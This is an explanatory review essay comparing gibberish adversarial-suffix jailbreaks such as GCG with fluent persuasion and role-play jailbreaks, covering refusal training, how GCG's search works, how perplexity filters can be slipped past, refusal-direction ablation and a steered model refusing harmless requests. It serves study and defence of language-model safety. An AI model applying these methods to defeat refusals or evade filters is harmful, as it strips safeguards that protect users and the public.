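# Whether gibberish attacks and persuasion jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in language models

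## Refusal training and two ways of defeating it

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes such a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of near-random characters to the request. Others wrap the request in fluent language, such as a role for the model to play or an argument that answering is justified. Both kinds can produce the same harmful answer, even though a human reader would see almost nothing in common between them.

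### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering or declining. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond helpfully to requests, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Developers often mix the safety examples into the instruction data instead of training on them separately.

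Refusal training is a late and rather small addition to a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the largest reasoning model, building the base model took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The Instruct version then went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning (earning rewards for good outputs). About 5% of the prompts in the supervised stage (110,295 of 2,152,112) came from three safety datasets.

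Refusal training is effective, at least against plain requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had another model judge whether each answer gave real help. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final Instruct model 3.9%. The rate was lowest, at 3.0%, straight after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it again, even though about a tenth of the prompts in that stage came from the same safety datasets. The released models differ in several ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the safety examples. The rate also fell to 10.3% in a variant trained from the base model on instruction-following tasks alone, which suggests that part of the drop comes from something other than learned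 refusal.

The simplest refusal is a short reply that apologises and declines. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separate safety refusals from replies to requests that exceed the model's abilities, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that the model turns down by mistake. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that penalises outputs in proportion to the severity of the harm and rewards whatever help remains possible. A model trained this way may give a borderline request a partial answer that leaves out the actionable detail, so the success of a jailbreak becomes a matter of degree.

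### An automated search and a fluent appeal

The best-known method for producing gibberish jailbreaks is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a block of tokens, the optimized suffix. The search does not aim directly at a harmful answer. Its target is an agreeable opening that restates the request, on the theory that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of that opening, the search tries to minimise

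$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is the same as making the opening as probable as possible. At each step the program uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps in the suffix would lower this loss. It runs the model on a sample of those swaps, keeps the best one and starts again. The loss has no term for readability, and the suffixes that come out typically look like debris: bits of words, punctuation and code.

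GCG needs access to a model's weights, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. In tests on 2023 models, Zou and colleagues obtained harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes optimized on open models also succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Claude.

A semantic jailbreak is ordinary prose, written by a person or another model, and requires no access to the target model's gradients or weights. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) discusses a widely shared example known as DAN, which surrounds the request with dense instructions for playing a character. Persuasion attacks rephrase the request as an appeal. In a typical automated version, a second model paraphrases each request using several known persuasion techniques, and the attacker keeps whichever paraphrase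 works best. The attack depends on the wording, and a person reading the prompt can see what the attacker is trying to do.

The two methods have some common origins. Zou and colleagues took the idea of an agreeable opening from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, and Wei and colleagues point out that the DAN prompt also dictates how the reply should begin. This common target makes a shared weakness more plausible than the prompts' appearance would suggest, but it does not establish a common mechanism, since a model might produce the same first words through quite different internal processes.

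### Perplexity

Researchers put a number on "gibberish" with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens to which the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each given the tokens before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every token instead has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000, whatever the length of the text. Fluent prose tends to have low perplexity, while optimized suffixes tend to have high perplexity.

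The product in this formula has the same form as the one in GCG's loss, but it is taken over the prompt instead of the reply. A GCG suffix is thus typically improbable text that makes a particular reply probable. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it and which part of the text is scored, so the perplexity of a suffix alone is not comparable with that of a whole prompt, most of which may be readable.

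### What counts as a success

Studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge classifies as harmful compliance. Both the judge and the definition of an attempt vary between studies. Many studies count a harmful request as a success if any of several tries works, while *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, counts conversations.

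An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method, which only varied the model's sampling settings, scored 89%. GCG had one response per request and the rival had 392. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is more effective.

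Judges, which decide whether an attack succeeded, are the harder problem. Early GCG work used a list of phrases, reproduced in the appendix of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of them. The list includes apologies but also single words such as "illegal", so a reply that helps fully but warns that the act is illegal counts as a failure, while nonsense counts as a success. Later judges are language models or trained classifiers, and they disagree too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on the same human-labelled replies. The best agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on another. On the second dataset, which left out explicit refusals, humans had labelled as failures about a third of the replies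 that the JailbreakBench judge, one of the weakest, marked as successes.

These errors would matter less if they fell evenly on all attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate one should expect to observe is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed 20% of the time and the judge catches 90% of real successes for each. If it miscounts 5% of failures for one attack and 30% for the other, the observed rates will be 22% and 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect a gap of this kind between gibberish and fluent attacks, because a meaningless suffix may confuse the model into rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

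There is some direct evidence of how far the choice of judge can move the comparison. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG and a persuasion attack on the same 50 requests against Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, and scored the results in three ways. The mean success rates were:

| Judge | GCG | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 66% | 62% |
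| Trained classifier | 21% | 7% |
| Language model with a scoring rubric | 27% | 53% |

The two attacks score nearly the same under the phrase list, GCG scores much higher under the classifier, and persuasion scores much higher under the rubric. The conditions were unequal, since the persuasion attack had five prompts per request and GCG had one, and the model that applied the rubric had also written the persuasive paraphrases. Even so, claims that one kind of attack is stronger, or that a defence works better against one of them, need support from more than one judge.

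### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Success rates cannot show why an attack works. For that, researchers examine the numbers inside the model. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, carries one long vector for each token, known as the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

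where $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of a further processing step on the token's own vector.

Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template, so the chat-template tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply are the same for every request. Any differences in their vectors must come from the text before them. They are also the last tokens the model processes before it begins to answer, so they are a natural place to look for signs of a coming refusal.

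To find such signs, researchers often compute a direction. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the vectors at a chosen layer and token for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector, a difference of means, points from "typical harmless request" towards "typical harmful request". It has three common uses:

- **Steering** adds the vector to the residual stream, $x' = x + r$, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
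- **Ablation** removes whatever part of $x$ lies along the direction: $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In two dimensions, ablating the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4).
- A **probe** changes nothing. It measures how far $x$ extends along a direction, or applies some other simple classifier, and uses the result to predict a property of the input.

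A probe can show that information is present in a model, while steering and ablation test whether changing that information alters what the model does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports results for a harm direction used for both probing and steering in a small Qwen model, under an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. As a probe, the direction flagged every harmful prompt with no false alarms. Steering with the same direction restored refusal on 71–83% of harmful prompts at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones.

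Much later work builds on an experiment by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activation between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the chat-template tokens, and selected the vector that worked best on a separate validation set. Ablating this vector at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Writing the ablation permanently into the weights changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family,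 so the edit did not work simply by damaging the model.

This vector is called the refusal direction, though its discoverers noted in an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that a person could interpret. The claim that there is a single direction also needs some qualification. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that many were clearly distinct, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. When they ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a harmfulness direction, separable from the refusal direction,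 that tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful.

### One weakness or two

Arditi and colleagues also found that optimized suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Gibberish attacks and semantic jailbreaks exploit the same weakness if persuasive paragraphs also suppress that direction, rather than getting the model to answer some other way.

The answer matters to anyone defending a model. A filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts may stop many optimized suffixes, but it is unlikely to catch a well-written appeal. Training a model to recognise manipulative role-play might do nothing against gibberish strings. If both attacks exploit the same weakness, fixing it could protect against both. Otherwise, a defence against one may not stop the other, and a good score against GCG would be poor evidence of safety against persuasion.

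## Where the line between gibberish and meaningful attacks falls

A GCG suffix and a role-play prompt differ in at least four ways: their perplexity, whether a search program or a person wrote them, whether their effect comes from a short span that a defender could cut out, and whether people can read them. If the two work differently inside a model, any of these differences could be the reason. Attacks that combine these properties in other ways can help separate their effects.

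### A two-part definition

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the audit of prompt defences, sets two conditions for calling a jailbreak semantic. The prompt must be fluent natural language, with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and it must contain no compact run of tokens whose removal would make the attack fail. The second condition reflects the idea that a semantic attack works through the prompt's meaning.

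The first condition needs a cut-off, and researchers do not agree on one. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts with a perplexity below 150 as natural, while the audit cites earlier work that put the best threshold for catching GCG strings near 1,000. A readable request can also mask a gibberish suffix. If a prompt consists of a request with $n_a$ tokens and a suffix with $n_b$ tokens, its overall perplexity is

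$$\text{PPL} = \text{PPL}_a^{\,n_a/(n_a+n_b)} \times \text{PPL}_b^{\,n_b/(n_a+n_b)}.$$

If a 30-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 10-token suffix has a perplexity of 2,000 given the request, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 63. That counts as "natural" by the standard of 150, even though a quarter of the prompt is gibberish.

The choice of scoring model can matter just as much. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of prompts from several attacks. Requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, averaged about 87. Requests in Zulu averaged more than 1,000. A Zulu speaker could read these prompts easily, but GPT-2 learned mostly from English. Base64 uses only 64 characters, which probably limits how surprising each short token can be.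 A perplexity score can thus disagree with human readability in both directions. *BitBypass* (2025) used other small models and safety classifiers for scoring and found high perplexities for Base64.

The second condition works poorly for short, readable attacks. One old technique, described in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), adds a sentence asking the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The sentence is fluent and works because of what it asks for, but deleting it leaves a plain harmful request, so the attack is not semantic under the audit's definition. Longer role-play prompts pose a similar problem, since removing the entire scenario would often leave a request that the model refuses. The audit found that deleting up to half of each prompt from the end did not change the success rate, but this does not rule out a removable passage elsewhere. Whether these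 prompts count as semantic depends largely on how short a passage must be to qualify as "compact".

A GCG suffix is also not quite self-contained. In one example from *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), the same optimized tokens worked after the request but failed before it. *Mask-GCG* (2025) found that some tokens in optimized suffixes are redundant, and in one case cut a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. Some tokens in a removable span may therefore do nothing, while the effect of the others depends on their position relative to the request.

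### Sorting attacks by perplexity and origin

Perplexity and origin are the easiest of the four properties to separate. The table gives a typical attack for each combination of the two, though the placement of Base64 is uncertain because of the disagreement over scoring models.

| | Found by search | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **High perplexity** | GCG suffixes: unreadable | Base64 requests: unreadable to most people, but with a recoverable meaning |
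| **Low perplexity** | Fluency-constrained suffixes: mostly readable | Role-play: readable |

Attacks can fall anywhere between gibberish and natural prose, and automated searches that constrain fluency can avoid gibberish. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that builds prompts gradually while keeping their perplexity below a limit, and reports an average success rate of 89.41% across 18 models. Such a limit does not guarantee natural prose, however. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a generator trained to produce readable suffixes, and some of its output still looked unnatural. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes a search whose suffixes have lower perplexity than GCG's because they consist of tokens related to formatting, but they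 are still nonsense.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) offers a more controlled comparison. They measured how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a large body of text, and set a limit on the resulting perplexity that 99.9% of natural text would pass. The limit applied to every window of eight tokens, so a readable request could not hide an odd suffix. Standard GCG prompts mostly failed this test. When the search could only choose tokens that passed, GCG's average success rate across ten models fell from 28% to 24%. The rate for another attack, PRS, fell from 89% to 82%. Most of these successes therefore did not depend on extremely improbable text. However, the limit was deliberately lenient, and a string of fairly common word pairs can still be meaningless, so the result does not show that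 the constrained attacks were fluent.

PRS also belongs partly in each of the table's columns. It places the request and a suffix found by search inside a hand-written template, so a success could come from the template, the suffix or both together. It is a poor example of either kind of attack unless someone tests the parts separately.

A request encoded in Base64 looks like noise to most people, but anyone with a decoder can recover it exactly, and so can a sufficiently capable model. The attack requires no search. Wei and colleagues use it in an argument about the limits of safety training. A Base64 request is a gibberish attack in a different sense from a GCG suffix, because the unreadable text contains the request itself, while GCG adds unreadable text to a request in plain language.

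Random respelling is harder to classify. Scattered typos raise a prompt's perplexity without hiding its meaning, and a program can add them without querying the target model. But an attacker who tries many random versions and keeps one that works is doing a crude search. The audit offers some indirect evidence that such noise can weaken refusal. On Microsoft's Phi-4, a defence that makes random character edits raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks from 24% to 38%. These prompts were already jailbreaks, and the defence took a majority vote across ten edited copies, so this is not a test of respelling as an attack on its own.

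Sources disagree most openly about attacks written by another model. In PAIR, an attacking model drafts a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. The audit classes PAIR as a token-level attack, along with GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. It describes their output as statistically unusual text, usually in a compact suffix. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) instead counts PAIR among attacks that use coherent, meaningful prompts, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) groups model-written attacks with human-written ones at the "prompt level". *TERM* (2026) describes AutoDAN as a readable, natural-language attack.

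The evidence on PAIR favours the audit's critics. Boreiko and colleagues represent a PAIR prompt as a rewritten request with no separate suffix, and Hossain and colleagues measured average perplexities between 37 and 60 for PAIR. These perplexity figures need some care, because the averages for GCG range from 21 to 1,025 depending on the target model. Even so, PAIR appears to meet both parts of the audit's definition of a semantic jailbreak. PAIR and GCG both find prompts by trial and error, but so does a persuasion attack that generates several paraphrases and keeps the best. How a prompt was found therefore cannot be what makes an attack semantic.

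Classifying attacks by mechanism avoids some of these problems. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts hand-written and other prompt-based jailbreaks into seven families, with persuasion in one and encoding in another. But sorting attacks this way presupposes an account of how they work. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, attribute PAIR and persuasion to a model's helpfulness overriding its safety goals, and GCG suffixes to gaps in what safety training covered. They also place harmful requests reworded in the past tense in the second group. Those requests are fluent, so even on this view, grouping attacks by mechanism does not separate prose from gibberish.

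### Whether garbled suffixes carry meaning

The table treats GCG suffixes as unreadable, which leaves open whether they mean anything to a model. Kumar and colleagues state that such suffixes lack semantic meaning, but several experiments with other machine-made strings suggest that a string's appearance is not good evidence of this.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible prompts that produce much the same behaviour as natural ones, and often do so on other models too. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled strings from which models could reconstruct a given passage, then asked ordinary questions about the garbled passages. Models retained 82.0% of their normal accuracy on questions about invented entities, which they could not answer from memory, and 61.6% on simple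 arithmetic problems.

Keywords left over from the original passages cannot explain all of this. As a control, Duan and colleagues shuffled each passage's words and inserted special characters. Among models not used in the search, average accuracy on the invented entities was 98% with natural text, 80% with the searched-for strings and 54% with the shuffled ones. The search had evidently added something that models could use. But it looked for strings that preserve meaning, while GCG's loss rewards only a response that opens by agreeing, so a GCG suffix might contain nothing similar.

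In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a garbled prompt affect the output. They used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a language model produce a particular harmless continuation, then deleted and replaced tokens one at a time. In their main experiment, with 208 prompts, they could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the output. The last token almost always had to stay, and often led naturally into the continuation. Of the other tokens that mattered, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords loosely connected to the output. A garbled prompt can thus contain a few meaningful pieces surrounded by padding. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect because these prompts had to supply the whole topic, whereas a GCG suffix follows a request that already states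 it.

The most direct evidence from jailbreaks themselves comes from *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which reports recognisable fragments in suffixes produced by an improved version of GCG. One suffix contained words that seemed to ask for an explanation of Scotland, and the model replied that it would answer the harmful request and then explain Scotland. Another had fragments naming a person, a sarcastic style and a single-sentence format, all of which appeared in the opening of a reply. Several suffixes also contained pieces of the agreeable opening that the search was meant to elicit. The replies are good evidence that the model treated at least some of the apparent gibberish as instructions.

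They are weaker evidence that those instructions caused the model to comply. Li and colleagues suggest that a harmless second topic may divert the model from the harmful one, but a model that had already stopped refusing for another reason could also follow a stray request about Scotland. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing only the readable fragments in one test and only the rest of the suffix in another. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers a rival explanation that does not depend on content, tracing the effect of GCG suffixes to their unusual dominance of the model's attention just before it replies.

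Li and colleagues next had a language model interpret each garbled suffix and rewrite the whole prompt as fluent prose. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14. Across seven commercial models, the garbled prompts succeeded on an average of 42.6% of requests, rewriting alone on 61.8%, and the full method, which adds two other steps, on 81.8%.

The translation may not reveal what the suffix meant, because the translating model also received the harmful request, the intended opening of the reply and the information that the suffix worked. It was also encouraged to use its imagination. A capable model could write a persuasive or stylised jailbreak from those instructions with little help from the suffix. The natural control would be to give the same model a random string, or a suffix that had failed, and allow it the same number of attempts.

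In another of the study's experiments, the translator and target model stayed the same, but success rates ranged from 25.5% to 65.5% depending on which suffix the translator received. The suffix therefore seems to affect the quality of the rewritten attack. It may carry over what made the original attack work, or some suffixes may just prompt the translator to invent better attacks. The study shows that one can write a fluent attack from a garbled one, but not that the two work for the same reason.

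### The property each theory needs

If an attack works because its input is unlike natural text, then the text's improbability should be what matters, regardless of who or what produced it or whether a defender can cut it out. Perplexity measures this only roughly, because the relevant comparison is with the target model's own training data, and a GPT-2 score may be a poor guide to that. If an optimized suffix remains just as effective when the search is restricted to truly ordinary prose, its success must have some other explanation.

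The safety-training explanation does not require a prompt to be improbable. In one version, competing objectives, the model's tendency to follow instructions or continue text outweighs its tendency to refuse. The attack then depends on what the prompt gets the model to do, and readable fragments in a suffix could contribute to this as much as a role-play scenario. In the other version, mismatched generalization, the model's abilities extend to an input that its safety training does not cover. The model must understand the input, whether or not a person can, and this version applies as readily to a fluent past-tense question as to Base64.

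Neither theory depends on whether an attack was found by search or written by hand. A search keeps whatever lowers its loss, so a single suffix may exploit strange text, instructions or both. Whether an attack sits in a removable span matters mainly for defences that delete text. GCG suffixes remain the clearest gibberish attacks, and role-play and persuasion the clearest semantic jailbreaks, but a difference between them supports the first theory only if it varies with how improbable the text is when meaning is held constant.

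## The account that blames inputs unlike natural text

In 2013, two research groups independently found that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. One explanation of these altered images, known as adversarial examples, also applies easily to gibberish jailbreaks. The explanation is that training shapes a model's behaviour on the kind of data it sees and leaves its behaviour on everything else largely to chance. If this is right, a GCG suffix works by giving the model input unlike its training data. A persuasive paragraph is ordinary language, so it would have to work some other way.

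### The thin region of natural data

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a thin, smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. This surface is called the data manifold, and an input away from it is off-manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of this size, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation between images.

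A toy case shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all natural data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. Points with positive $x_1$ belong to class A and points with negative $x_1$ to class B. A classifier computes the score

$$s = x_1 + 10x_2$$

and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The classifier makes no mistakes on natural data, because $x_2$ is always zero and the second term vanishes. Now take the natural point (1, 0), which has a score of 1. A step of 0.2 off the line, to (1, −0.2), moves the score by 2, to −1, and the answer flips. To change the score this much without leaving the line, one would have to move ten times as far, to (−1, 0), and that point really does belong to class B.

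Training would never correct the weight of 10. If $L(s)$ is the training loss for one example and $w_2$ is the weight on $x_2$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = L'(s)\,x_2 = 0$$

for every natural input, so $w_2$ keeps whatever value it had at the start. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. The part of each hidden unit's weights that points out of the subspace stays at its random initial value. If the data leave enough dimensions unused, a small step in those dimensions will very probably flip the network's answer, and the same step works on many inputs. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large ones, makes the network more robust. The proof covers only simple networks in which the output weights stay fixed, but it shows that the toy case is more than a trick of its two dimensions.

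### Competing explanations of adversarial images

In the toy case, the steep slope off the line is an accident that training fails to remove. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training creates such slopes. On their account, the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier switches from one answer to another) moves close to the data manifold early in training. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep slopes off the manifold make this easier because a small bend in the boundary is then enough to fit an image. They also mean that a small change to any natural image can produce the wrong answer.

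To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part off it. In their examples, the part along the manifold made meaningful changes, such as blackening strokes of an 8 to make it resemble a 2, but barely affected the classifier. The part off the manifold looked like noise and came close to changing the classifier's answer.

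Adversarial examples can also stay on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues report that earlier work by David Stutz and others classed these as generalization errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on inputs a model might really encounter. Under this distinction, fluent jailbreaks would be generalization errors and gibberish jailbreaks would be off-manifold examples, so fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

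Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared natural images of a class with the inputs that a network assigns to that class. To find such inputs, they started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. By one measure, natural images of a class varied in about 10 dimensions, while the inputs the network assigned to that class varied in about 3,060 of the available 3,072. A second measure gave about 20 dimensions for the natural images and at least 500 for the network's inputs. If the region a network labels "cat" nearly fills the space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions tended to be harder to fool, though other differences between the networks could contribute to this correlation.

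The main rival explanation is that adversarial changes exploit patterns the network was right to learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if this still holds after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed:

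$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make it misleading. People may be unable to see such a pattern, but training a network only for accuracy does not stop the network from using it.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A person might see a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. When the false labels instead followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%.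 The alterations must have contained information that also helps classify natural photographs.

This view readily explains why adversarial examples often fool several networks at once, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer between networks as the main problem their own model leaves open. They offer a geometric reading of the mislabelling experiment, in which training on images shifted off the manifold produces nearly the same boundary as before, and they regard the two views as largely complementary. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that sceptics who tried to refute the experiment instead replicated and extended it. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some examples that do not exploit useful features.

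For jailbreaks, the disagreement is about whether a suffix is an essentially arbitrary string to which the model's output happens to be very sensitive, or whether it contains patterns the model had already learned before anyone attacked it.

### What could replace distance in text

Text has no equivalent of a 0.2 step. The smallest possible edit swaps one token for another, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The idea of a thin region does survive, however, and a rough count shows how thin it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 20-token strings is

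$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

At a perplexity of 20, equivalent to 20 equally likely choices per token, only about $20^{20} \approx 10^{26}$ of the possible 20-token strings are ordinary text, or one in every $10^{68}$. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

The count also provides a more ordinary explanation of why GCG suffixes are unreadable. There are far more gibberish strings than readable ones, so a search that ignores readability will almost always end in gibberish. This would be true even if readable and unreadable strings were equally likely to cause a jailbreak. The appearance of the suffixes is therefore weak evidence that their strangeness makes them work. So is the success of perplexity filters, which work as long as the suffixes look odd. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG kept most of its success when limited to more common token pairs,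 which fits this explanation rather well.

Perplexity is the most convenient substitute for distance, but it measures how improbable a text is, not how far it lies from other texts. An obscure chemical name and a random string can have similar scores. One can also compare the model's activations for a prompt with those for a large sample of natural text, but the result depends on the layer and on what the sample contains. If the sample is all English prose, computer code will look off-manifold, even though pretraining data includes a great deal of code.

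It is also unclear whether there is a manifold for these inputs to leave. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether the vectors that represent individual tokens in several open models have the smooth structure around them that a manifold requires. The test often rejected this. The result concerns single tokens, and the activations for whole prompts might still be better behaved, but it is a reason to treat "off-manifold" as an analogy for text.

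It is also unclear which training data should count as natural. Pretraining text includes source code, broken formatting and other messy text from the web, some of which looks a bit like a GCG suffix. Safety training is much narrower, and Kumar and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on natural language and given gibberish little attention. A suffix could therefore be only moderately unusual compared with all of the model's training data, but unlike anything in its safety training.

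### Steering models with gibberish

The off-manifold account would gain support if gibberish could make a model do almost anything, as if it had no safety training. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested this by using GCG to write whole prompts instead of suffixes. They chose 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia, news titles, corporate emails and a set of harmful strings, and searched for a 20-token prompt that would make a model produce each one. The table shows how often the model's reply contained the exact target.

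| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

All four models were easiest to steer towards the harmful strings. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not extend to unusual prompts. But the comparison between target sets is not quite fair, because the sets also differed in how predictable their text was. The harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences, which had the highest success rates, also had the lowest average perplexity. Target length also had a large effect. For Vicuna 7B, success fell from 91% on targets of up to 10 tokens to below 20% on those longer than 22.

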